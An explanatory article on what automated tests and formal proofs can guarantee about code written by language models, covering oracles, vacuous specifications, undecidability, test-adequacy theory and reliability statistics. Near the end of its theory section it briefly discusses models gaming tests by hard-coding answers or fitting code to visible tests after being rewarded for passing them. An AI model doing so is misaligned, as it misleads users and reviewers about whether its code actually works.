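# Can automated tests verify code written by language models? What tests guarantee about a program's behaviour

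## What a test checks, what a proof checks, and what "correct" means

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether the results are right. In formal verification, somebody writes down in a logical language what the program must do, and a machine checks step by step a proof that the program does it on every input. Nearly all software goes through some testing, but very little goes through formal verification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, say formal verification is rare because writing a proof has taken far more human labour than writing the program itself.

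The difference matters more now that language models write code and teams accept most of it because it passes automated tests. Sauce Labs, a testing company, surveyed 400 US executives and engineering leaders for *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026) and found that 83% of organisations had production code that was more than 10% AI-generated.

### A sorting function and its specification

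A program's *semantics* is the outputs and effects it produces for every possible input. For example, a function that sorts lists of whole numbers returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. It has no effects beyond its output, so its semantics can be pictured as an infinite table with a row for every possible list. Two programs with quite different text can have the same table. Insertion sort puts each number into its place in a growing sorted list, while quicksort splits the list around one of its numbers and sorts the pieces, but both return the same answers.

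A *specification* states what a program must do. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, counts a function as a correct sorting algorithm when, for every list, the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. A list is in order when no element is larger than the one after it, so empty and one-element lists are always in order. The output is a rearrangement when each number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input. This specification doesn't fix the method, so insertion sort and quicksort both meet it. It doesn't fix the speed either, so a program could meet it and still be too slow to use on long lists.

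A specification is *formal* when its author writes it in a logic that a machine can check against. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that a short Python function that checks an output is enough for some purposes. Many formal specifications have two parts, which *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes. The *precondition* states what must be true of the input, and the *postcondition* states how the input and output must be related.

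Whether a program is correct can depend on the precondition. One example in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* is a sorting function that takes only lists without duplicates. A program that deletes repeated numbers and then sorts would be correct under that description, because there would never be anything to delete. Without the precondition, the same program is wrong. "Correct" therefore always means "correct with respect to this specification", and a claim of correctness has no definite meaning without one.

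### How a test can mislead

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and the *test oracle*, which determines whether that output is right. The oracle may be a stored answer, a general property, a second program or a person. The first three parts are usually easy to supply, but the oracle is hard. Someone testing a leap-year function on the year 1900, for example, has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers available, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. A *test suite* is a finite collection of inputs, each with a way to judge the program's output.

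The *code generator* is whatever produces the program, here a language model or an agent built on one, with its version and settings. Suppose it returns the program that deletes duplicates and then sorts, and that the specification is the full one, with no precondition. Given 3, 1, 2, the program correctly returns 1, 2, 3. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3, which is wrong because a 3 is missing. The program passes every test whose list has no repeated element. When a suite accepts a wrong program, the result is a *false pass*, and this can happen with a suite of any size if none of its inputs trigger the fault.

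One test on a list with repeated numbers is enough to catch the duplicate-deleting program. The example test in the Software Foundations chapter happens to sort such a list: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5. The correct output has eleven numbers, but the program would return only seven.

Even with the right input, a test needs an adequate oracle. Suppose a developer builds the suite by running the current program and storing whatever it returns. The stored answer for 3, 1, 3 is then 1, 3, so the wrong program passes on the input that should have exposed it. Mughal and Bilal call such oracles implementation-derived. They catch later changes in behaviour but miss any bug that is already there. An oracle can also check too little. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes a quicksort that drops elements and still passes a test that checks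 only order. The duplicate-deleting program would pass that test on every list, so adding more inputs would not expose its bug.

### Letting a machine choose the inputs

People tend to test the cases they think of, and a person who thinks of duplicates has probably already handled them in the program. Several methods have a machine choose the inputs instead.

*Property-based testing* checks a general rule on many automatically generated inputs. The tester writes the rule ("the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input") and describes what the inputs look like, and a library generates the inputs and checks the rule on each one. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, draws 100 inputs by default, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. The rule covers all inputs but the test tries only a sample, so whether it finds a fault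 depends on how the library draws that sample. Suppose each list holds ten numbers drawn evenly from a million possible values. A list of ten contains 45 pairs, so the chance of any match is about 45 in a million, and a run of 100 lists has less than one chance in 200 of including a repeat. The duplicate-deleting program would almost certainly pass. If the numbers are drawn from 0 to 9 instead, nearly every list contains a repeat. Library authors know about this problem. Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a slide talk from the testing company Antithesis, mentions that deliberately generating duplicate values is part of what makes such libraries good at finding faults.

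*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs to find failures. Its simplest oracle is a crash, which needs no specification. The duplicate-deleting program never crashes, so fuzzing with that oracle would find nothing wrong, however long it ran.

*Differential testing* runs two programs that should agree on the same inputs and looks for differences. If the duplicate-deleting program is compared with an established sorting function, it fails on the first list with a repeat. These methods overlap; *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) treats property-based testing as a form of fuzzing, and random differential testing as property-based testing in which the property is agreement. Differential testing gets around the oracle problem, but it requires trusting the second program. Mughal and Bilal warn that this trust is less justified the less independent the two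 programs are, and least justified when one model writes several versions and uses their agreement as the expected answer. If the model mishandles duplicates in one version, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

### What a proof covers

A passed test suite establishes that the program's output meets the specification for the inputs in the suite, provided that the oracle is sound. A proof establishes this for every input that satisfies the precondition. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an earlier edition of the textbook chapter, contains both kinds of claim in one file. One statement covers only a list of digits of pi, and Coq, the program that checks the proofs, verifies it by running the sorting function on that list. The chapter's closing theorem begins with "for all lists". Running the function can never establish this theorem, so it is proved by reasoning about the program's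 text.

If the oracle is sound, one failed test proves that a bad input exists, because the test supplies that input. A failed attempt at a proof is inconclusive, because the program may be wrong, or it may be correct and the proof just hard to find.

The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (dated August 1969; second edition April 1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about the number of possible inputs, which people usually leave out when they quote the line. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The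 circuit would only ever perform a negligible fraction of them, but nobody could predict which, so it had to get every one right.

"Never" is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing every input proves a function correct when it has finitely many inputs. A function of a single 8-bit number has only 256, which a computer can try in an instant. Dijkstra's claim also assumed that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs, a condition the famous line omits. A tester who knows something about the program's structure can sometimes learn more from a finite set of tests, within limits set by theorems. In *Structured programming*, another paper of August 1969, Dijkstra drew the stricter conclusion that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone.

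A full proof must also settle whether the program finishes. *Partial correctness* means that whenever the program returns an answer, the answer meets the specification. *Total correctness* means that the program also always returns an answer. A sorting function that loops forever on every list is partially correct, because it never returns a wrong answer. A tester running that function would eventually stop waiting and record a failure, but would not have shown that the function never finishes.

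Even a complete proof depends on the *proof checker*, which is itself a program. It also depends on an accurate description of how the programming language behaves, a compiler that translates the program faithfully, and hardware that runs the result as designed. These form the *trusted base*, and a fault in any of them can cause a program with a valid proof to produce a wrong output.

### How a specification can mislead

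Without its second part, the specification only requires that "the output is in order". A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this requirement. The empty list is in order by definition, so a one-line proof correctly shows that the program meets the specification for every input, even though the program is useless. A specification is *vacuous* when it is so weak that wrong programs satisfy it, and in the extreme case all programs do.

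Vacuous specifications occur in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They inspected by hand five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and data source. They judged roughly 9% of these specifications too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. For some weak specifications, the models had returned trivial programs, which the researchers rightly counted as correct because they met every stated requirement.

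Models also write weak specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn informal problems into formal specifications, one task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model gpt5.3-codex wrote a condition that excluded only pairs in which both numbers are even. The pair 3 and 6 satisfies that condition, although 3 divides both, so a wrong program could have had a valid proof. A weak specification is arguably worse than a weak test suite, because readers assume a proof settles whether the program is correct.

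One remedy is to test the specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* does this by having a language model try to prove that a known correct pair of input and output satisfies the specification, then try again with the output corrupted. If the second proof succeeds, the specification is too permissive. For the order-only specification, the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output would reveal the weakness. But somebody has to think of trying an empty output, so testing a specification, like testing a program, depends on choosing the right cases.

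Another remedy is to write the specification twice. Princeton University's chapter gives one definition of "in order" that compares neighbours and another that compares any two positions, and the reader proves that they are equivalent. According to the chapter, agreement raises confidence in the specification but doesn't prove it right. For instance, it would not have revealed a missing second part, because neither definition of order rules out lost elements.

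Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means checking that a program meets its specification, from *validation*, which means checking that it is the right program to build. Someone who asks for a sorted mailing list may well want each address only once. For that person, the duplicate-deleting program is right and the fully proved sorting function, which keeps duplicates, is wrong. No proof about the program can settle this, because it depends on what the person wants.

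Language models add a risk because they fill gaps in a request with their own assumptions. Keefer asked one for a fast solver for the bin packing problem, in which items have to go into as few containers as possible. The model returned a fast approximate method and accurately described it in a comment as getting close to the best number of containers without being guaranteed to reach it. The code could have passed a check against that description, but Keefer had not wanted an approximation. Keefer then wrote a property-based test that compared the fast program with a reference program on random inputs, which made the unstated requirement explicit. Keefer concedes that requirements were easy to express this way in the examples chosen for the talk, and that much real software is messier.

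## Theory: which programs a finite set of tests can settle

Suppose the specification is exactly what its author wants, the oracle never errs, and a program passes every test in the suite. Whether this determines what the program does on all other inputs is a mathematical question, and theorists had worked out most of the answer by the mid-1980s. A finite suite is enough for some restricted kinds of program, occasionally with very few tests, but not for programs in general.

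### A wrong program for every suite

For any finite suite of tests of a function that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, somebody can write an incorrect program that passes. One such program stores the right answers, n(n+1)/2, for the tested values of n and returns −1 for every other value. A subtler one computes n(n+1)/2 but returns −1 for a single number missing from the suite. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, relies on this second construction. The construction needs only one untested input, so it still works after ten million more tests are added. It also applies to property-based testing and fuzzing, because any run of either tries finitely many inputs.

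Any given wrong program fails on some input, so one well-chosen test would catch it. But no single finite suite catches every wrong program, because once a suite is fixed, a wrong program can be built to pass it.

A tester who tried n = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever would eventually find every wrong answer. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, built a theory on such growing sequences of tests, and required only that each error appear somewhere in the sequence, possibly very far out. However, the tester can never tell from the results whether the sequence has gone far enough.

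### What no algorithm can decide, and why proofs can still be checked

Reading a program's text as well as running it often solves the problem for a particular program, but no automatic method does so for all programs. The reason goes back to the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could use it to write a program, D, that takes a program's text and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the algorithm answers yes and stops if it answers no. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly when the algorithm answers that it doesn't, so the algorithm is wrong about D.

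Correctness is just as hard to decide. For any program P with a fixed input, we can write a function to sum the integers from 1 to n that first runs P for n steps, then returns −1 if P has stopped and n(n+1)/2 otherwise. This function always gives an answer, and it is correct for every n exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether each such function is correct would therefore solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's semantics except those that all programs have or that none have.

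If P stops after a billion steps, the same function is right for every n below a billion and wrong from there on, so it passes every test that uses only smaller values of n.

Amrollahi and colleagues call undecidability a stronger limitation than finiteness, since no amount of fuzzing can overcome it. They are right, but it applies equally to any automatic tool that tries to judge all programs by analysing their text. Proofs avoid this limitation because a proof checker only has to confirm each step of the proof it is given, which doesn't require a method that works for every program. Suppose P consists of a loop that does nothing and has no exit. A person or a language model can supply a short proof that P never stops, and therefore that the summing function never returns −1, for the checker to confirm. To prove that an ordinary loop finishes, one usually identifies a whole number that gets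 smaller on each round and can't fall below zero, such as the number of terms still to be added.

However, any sound proof system leaves some correct programs without a proof. Suppose one contained a proof for every correct summing function of the kind above. A computer could then go through all possible proofs in order of length while also testing n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the computer could decide whether any such function is correct, which is impossible. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore claim only that proofs provide "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

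### When passing tests amounts to a proof

In the 1970s, theorists tried to state the conditions under which a passed suite would prove a program correct. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, approached this through the *test criterion*, a rule that determines which test sets count as thorough. "Execute every line at least once" is one such rule. They defined two properties that a criterion can have for a given program:

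- It is *reliable* if the test sets that satisfy it all give the same verdict: either the program passes every one of them or it fails every one.
- It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals an error.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing a single test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed but had an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some test set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program would then fail every such set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

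The program from the previous section that deletes duplicates before sorting shows that a criterion can have one property without the other. The program passes every test that meets the criterion "one list of three different numbers", so that criterion is reliable but not valid. "One list of any three numbers" is valid, because 3, 1, 3 exposes the fault, but it isn't reliable, because 3, 1, 2 does not. "One list with a repeated number" has both properties. But the tester has to suspect a problem with duplicates already to choose it, and it might well be useless for a sorting program with a different fault.

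Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that meeting familiar criteria, such as testing every statement or even every path through a program, is usually not enough to prove the program correct. Suppose a program should return n(n+1)/2 but returns n × n instead. It has one line and one path, so a test at n = 1 executes all of it, and the test passes because both formulas give 1.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, summarises an objection that Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand raised in 1980. For any given program, every criterion is automatically valid, reliable or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that no permitted test set reveals, so the program passes all of them, which makes the criterion reliable. Having one property is therefore no achievement, and whether a criterion has both depends on the program's errors, which the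 tester is trying to find. Bougé concludes, rightly it seems, that testing in this theory is a special kind of proof. It combines the mechanical work of running the tests with a mathematical argument that the criterion has both properties, which running tests can't supply.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, applied the word "reliable" to a single test set, which is reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a small reliable set, because any set, even an empty one, is reliable for a correct program, and a single failing input is enough for an incorrect one. But Howden proved that no algorithm can find a reliable set for every program. Such an algorithm would produce a reliable set for the summing function built around P, and a finite number of tests would then settle whether the function is correct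 and so whether P ever stops. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then largely gave up the search for ideal criteria and looked for workable approximations, such as coverage.

### Comparing a program with its alternatives

Another line of work started by considering which other programs could have been written. In 1982, Budd and Angluin distinguished two notions of correctness, which Bergadano and Gunetti restate in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. The first assumes that, at least in principle, there is a known correct program to compare with. A test set is good enough if agreeing with the correct program on the set implies agreeing with it on every input.

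The second notion suits the more common case in which nobody has a correct program. The tester names a set of alternative programs and assumes that at least one of them is correct. A test set is *adequate* if every alternative either behaves exactly like the program under test on all inputs or differs from it on some input in the set. If the program gives the right answer on every test in an adequate set, it gives the same answers there as the correct alternative. The two must then behave alike on all inputs, so the program is correct.

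Bergadano and Gunetti turned this into a method for generating tests. Their system looks for an alternative that agrees with the program on the tests so far, finds an input on which the two differ, adds that input to the tests and repeats. Suppose the program computes n(n+1)/2 and the alternatives are n², 2n − 1 and n + 1. With no tests yet, the system could start with n². The input 2 rules it out, because n² gives 4 where the program gives 3. The other two alternatives also give 3 for that input, but the input 0 rules them out, because they give −1 and 1 where the program gives 0. These two tests are therefore adequate for the three alternatives. If a person confirms that 3 and 0 are the right answers, and one of the four formulas is correct, then the program is correct.

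The method depends on a way to tell whether two programs differ on any input. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, had already shown that this dependence is unavoidable. If an automatic method could always generate an adequate test set for a program, running the program and any alternative on that set would decide whether the two are equivalent. Since no algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general, adequate tests can be generated automatically only for classes of programs simple enough for an algorithm to decide it.

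The choice of alternatives also determines how many tests are needed. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, observes that the size of a test set depends on how strong its underlying assumptions are. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, gives a bound for the case where the program and the correct program both belong to a known finite set. A finite number of tests then settles whether the two are equivalent, and the expected number is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. For a million candidates, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20.

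### Three tests for a quadratic

Polynomials are the best-known class that a few tests can settle. A polynomial of degree at most 2 has the form an² + bn + c. Suppose a tester knows that a program computes some polynomial of this form and wants to check that it is n(n+1)/2. The program returns 0, 1 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The first result gives c = 0, the second gives a + b = 1, and the third gives 4a + 2b = 3. The only solution is a = b = ½, so the three tests prove that the program computes ½n² + ½n, which equals n(n+1)/2, for every n.

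The same holds for any degree d, with d + 1 tests. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 points, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d that is zero at all of those points. Such a polynomial can be zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are identical.

If the degree is unknown, the three tests prove very little. The formula n(n+1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2) also gives 0, 1 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, because the added term is zero at all three. At n = 3 the added term is 6, so the formula gives 12 instead of 6. A fourth test at n = 3 would catch this error, but n(n+1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) passes all four tests and gives 34 instead of 10 at n = 4. If the degree has no limit, a wrong formula can be built in this way to pass any finite set of tests.

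Testing differs subtly from learning. For example, a learner might see the values of an unknown polynomial one at a time and always guess the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. After finitely many values its guess is right and stays right, but the learner can never be sure that it has reached that point. Cherniavsky and Smith (1987) compared testing with this kind of inference in *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing*. According to Bergadano and Gunetti, Cherniavsky and Smith found many simple classes of programs that a learner can identify in this way, even though an adequate finite test set may not be found.

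A tester might find the degree by reading the program. If the program only adds and multiplies, with no loops or branches, counting the multiplications gives a limit on the degree. If a loop computes a sum, the tester also needs to know that summing a polynomial raises its degree by one. A loop that adds up i for i from 1 to n therefore computes a polynomial of degree 2, and once the tester has established this, three tests are enough to complete the proof.

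But the theorem applies only if the program's arithmetic matches the theorem's. In Java, the standard whole-number type holds values only up to 2,147,483,647, and larger results wrap round to negative ones. A Java program that multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result is right up to n = 46,340. At 46,341 the product is too large, and the program returns −1,073,716,337, although the correct answer is within the type's range. Amrollahi and colleagues mention a similar error in Java's library function for binary search, which added two positions before halving the sum. The overflow went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody had tested the function on large enough inputs.

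With several variables, the number of tests can become very large: settling a polynomial of degree d in n variables with fixed points may take (d + 1)ⁿ tests, which is 1,048,576 for degree 3 and ten variables. In 1978, DeMillo and Lipton published a method for program testing that needs far fewer. The tester draws the value of each variable at random from a set S. If the program computes a wrong polynomial, the chance that it gives the right answer at such a point is at most dn/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. If S has a million values, this bound is 3 in 100,000 for the example, and testing two independent points lowers it to below one in a billion. In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and DeMillo didn't state the result as a formal lemma because they were writing for software engineers. He credits Jack Schwartz with the tighter bound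 d/|S|.

These tests no longer give certainty, but the small chance of error comes only from the tester's random draw. The bound on that chance holds for every wrong polynomial within the degree limit, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the adversary doesn't know the draw in advance.

### Other classes that tests can settle

One test is sometimes enough to settle what a program does on every input. Budd and colleagues studied small programs in LISP, a language built around pairs, that could only take pairs apart and join pieces into new ones. Such a program can rearrange its input but can't choose different steps for different inputs. If every item in the test input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. A program that turns the pair (a, b) into (b, a) must therefore swap every pair it receives. A test on (a, a) wouldn't show whether the program had swapped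 the items. The result holds for programs that don't needlessly take a pair apart and rebuild it.

*Sorting networks* allow a less obvious reduction. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare positions 2 and 5 and swap the numbers if they are in the wrong order". The positions never depend on the data. By the *zero-one principle*, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length correctly sorts every list of that length. For ten positions, this means 1,024 tests are enough, instead of one for each of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten different numbers.

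Suppose the network puts some number a before a smaller number b in its output. Replace every input number that is at least a with 1, and every smaller number with 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparison leaves the zeros and ones where it left the numbers they stand for. The output therefore has a 1 where a was and a 0 where b was, which is the wrong order. So any network that fails to sort some list also fails on a list of zeros and ones. This is not true of sorting programs in general. A program that counts the zeros in its input, returns that many zeros and fills the rest with ones passes all 1,024 tests but can't sort 3, 1, 2.

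Programs that react to a stream of events need a different approach, because the right response may depend on all earlier events. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) covers programs whose control structure is a *finite-state machine*. Such a machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its next state and output depend only on its current state and input.

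Chow's running example is a machine that reads characters and prints any comments, which start with /* and end with */. It has four states: outside a comment, outside but just after a slash, inside a comment, and inside but just after a star. It distinguishes three kinds of input: a slash, a star and anything else. For every state and every input, the tester needs a sequence that brings the machine into that state and then applies that input. This takes 12 sequences, plus an empty one for the starting state. After each sequence, the tester has to identify the state the machine has reached. A slash in one run and a star in another are enough, because no two states give the same pair of responses. Running each of the 13 sequences once with each ending gives 26 test sequences of at most five characters.

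Chow proved that if the machine and the correct machine respond identically to these sequences, and neither has more than four states, they respond identically to every input sequence, however long. For each extra state the tester wants to allow for, the tests need one more step, with every possible input tried at that step. Allowing for two extra states increases the number of sequences from 26 to as many as 338.

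The method found errors that simpler criteria can miss, especially transitions that produce the right output but lead to the wrong state. Chow applied it by hand to a process-control module with five states and four inputs. The 48 test sequences exposed an error that suites covering every transition, or every pair of successive transitions, could have missed. In a graphics command language, about 400 sequences found eight errors, but tests covering every transition would have found them too.

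The limit on the number of states comes from outside the method. Chow writes that people have to judge it themselves, usually by looking at the design. A comment printer that works correctly until the ten-thousandth comment and then prints nothing would pass all 26 tests, but it needs thousands of extra states to keep count.

Even exhaustive testing involves an assumption of this kind, because trying every input once proves a function correct only if its answer depends on nothing but the input. A function that keeps a hidden counter, reads the clock or shares memory with another process can pass on every input and still give a wrong answer later. The time exhaustive testing takes depends on the size of the input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in less than five seconds. The same computer would need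 about seven months for the 2⁵⁴ multiplications that Dijkstra put at more than 10,000 years, and 585 years for a function of one 64-bit number.

### What could be assumed about a language model

In all these cases, passing the suite proves a program correct because every wrong program in some class fails it. Test guarantees therefore always depend on an assumption about which programs could have been written. Bougé states this assumption explicitly as a set of "potential implementations" that includes the real program. To get such a guarantee for code from a language model, someone has to specify that set.

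It is safe to assume that a model could return only finitely many programs, because its output has a maximum length. By the 1976 result, a finite test set exists that settles them all, but this is of no practical use because nobody could find it. The possible outputs include summing functions built around a program P that runs for an enormous time before it stops, and only an input at least as large as that running time exposes such a function. The longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of the length.

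A stronger assumption, from work on human programmers, is that the program is either correct or a few small changes away from a correct one. Budd and colleagues call this the *competent programmer hypothesis*. Tests then only have to rule out nearby programs. Testers usually check only single small changes, because they believe that tests which detect those will also detect combinations of them. Budd and colleagues proved this for one simple class of programs, tables of rules that map conditions to actions, provided that no two rules have the same actions. When they dropped that condition, they found two tables that disagree on some input even though the tests had ruled out all single changes.

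Whether language models are competent programmers in this sense is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. The bin-packing program that Keefer received used a different method from an exact solver and solved an easier problem, so small changes were unlikely to turn it into the exact solver Keefer wanted.

Another common assumption, which Bougé traces to Weyuker and Ostrand, is that the inputs fall into groups within which the program is either right on every input or wrong on every input. If so, one test per group is enough. The assumption fails if a group contains a single special case, or if the program simply stores the answers to the tests. Few people would expect a human colleague to submit a program that does this, but it is harder to rule out when a model can see the tests or was rewarded in training for passing them. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that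 training on test results may teach a model to write code that passes the tests but isn't necessarily correct. Keeping the tests hidden helps, because the model can't fit its program to inputs it doesn't know, but the hidden tests may still miss an input on which the program fails.

None of these theorems shows how often code that passes its tests is wrong. By the finiteness argument, some wrong program passes any given suite, but a code generator may hardly ever write one like it. For example, it would be unlikely to add n(n−1)(n−2) to a sum by accident. Amrollahi and colleagues are right that more tests can't produce a general guarantee, but it doesn't follow that well-tested code is often wrong. The positive theorems also don't show how much real software falls within their classes.

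The most defensible assumption is one about the program's form, because it can be checked by reading the code. A team could require the generator to write a calculation using only additions and multiplications, or to write control logic as an explicit table of states with no other variables. A simple tool can confirm that the code has the required form, and the theorem for that class of programs then applies whichever model wrote it. This check is a small proof about the text, so the guarantee depends on both proof and testing. It is less clear how much software could be written in these forms. In one project that Chow examined, the designers had used finite-state machines for the control structure of ten modules, which made up a quarter of the code. Even for those modules, the method checks only the order of operations, and the operations on the data need other tests.

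## Statistics: what a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

Random testing gives a weaker conclusion than the theorems about polynomials and finite-state machines, but it requires no knowledge of the program's form. If a program gives the right result on every randomly drawn test input, the tester can put an upper limit on its *failure rate*, the probability that it gives a wrong result on an input drawn from a stated distribution. This *input distribution* describes how often each input occurs, in testing or in real use.

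A program's failure rate can vary widely with the inputs it receives. The earlier Java program for n(n+1)/2 overflows from n = 46,341, although its whole-number type can hold the right answer up to n = 65,535. Its failure rate is about 29% if every n up to that limit is equally common, and zero if users never enter a number above 1,000.

### The 3/e rule

If a program's failure rate is e, one random test passes with probability 1 − e, and k independent tests all pass with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a fault that affects one input in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905.

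A program with failure rate e passes k independent tests in a row with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. If the tester wants that probability to be only 5%, then k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e for small e, k is about 3/e. The tester therefore needs roughly 30,000 passes without a failure for a rate of one in 10,000, and 3 billion for one in a billion. Conversely, after k passes and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/k. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

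The 95% confidence means that a program with a failure rate of e or more would pass such a run at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a program which has passed is 95% likely to have a failure rate below e, because that also depends on how often the code generator writes good programs, which differs from one model to another. The count of passed tests also applies to only one fixed program. If a test fails and somebody repairs the fault, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking the tester has to start again from zero.

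Code written by language models can contain faults that appear very rarely. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. One version returned a half-written value about once in 225 million reads. By the formula, a test of a million reads would miss this fault 99.6% of the time. The researchers' tests checked up to 1.07 billion reads in a run, and a run of that size would miss it less than 1% of the time.

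### Failure rates too low to test

A computer that tests a function a million times a second runs 3 billion tests in 50 minutes. Software that controls a machine in real time is much harder to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

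Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by using a *reliability growth model*. They test a program until it fails, repair it, repeat this several times, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the projected rate was acceptable, and the last bug would take 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

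Another proposal was to run several separately written programs and take the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. The objection seems at least as strong when one language model writes all three programs.

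In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then watches a system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so the engineer can give only even odds that it will last another t hours. To reduce the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion, the engineer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest levels of reliability.

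Systems that rarely receive input may be an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps much, since slow systems usually do more work for each input and somebody has to judge every answer. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

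Faster computers have changed the part of the argument about running time. Butler and Finelli's flight-control example handles ten inputs a second, so the required failure rate is about 2.8 in a million billion inputs. By the 3/e rule, that takes roughly a million billion tests. At a million tests a second each, a thousand machines could run them in less than two weeks if the program keeps no memory between inputs. But the tester would still need an oracle to check all those outputs. The input distribution would also have to be accurate for events that occur once in a million billion inputs, and nobody has the data for that.

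### What fuzzing has not yet reached

When a fuzzer has run for weeks without finding a failure, its users must decide whether to continue. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed treating this decision like a problem in ecology, where a biologist who has caught many butterflies estimates the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet seen. In software, a "species" can be a path through the program, and each input belongs to the species whose path it follows.

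Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good devised an estimate of the chance that the next input will belong to a new species, such as a program path that no earlier input has followed. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. This works because if one input is removed at random from the sample and then put back, it counts as a discovery only if no other input belongs to its species, and the chance of that is the same fraction. If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 40 paths have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input follows a new path is about four in a million.

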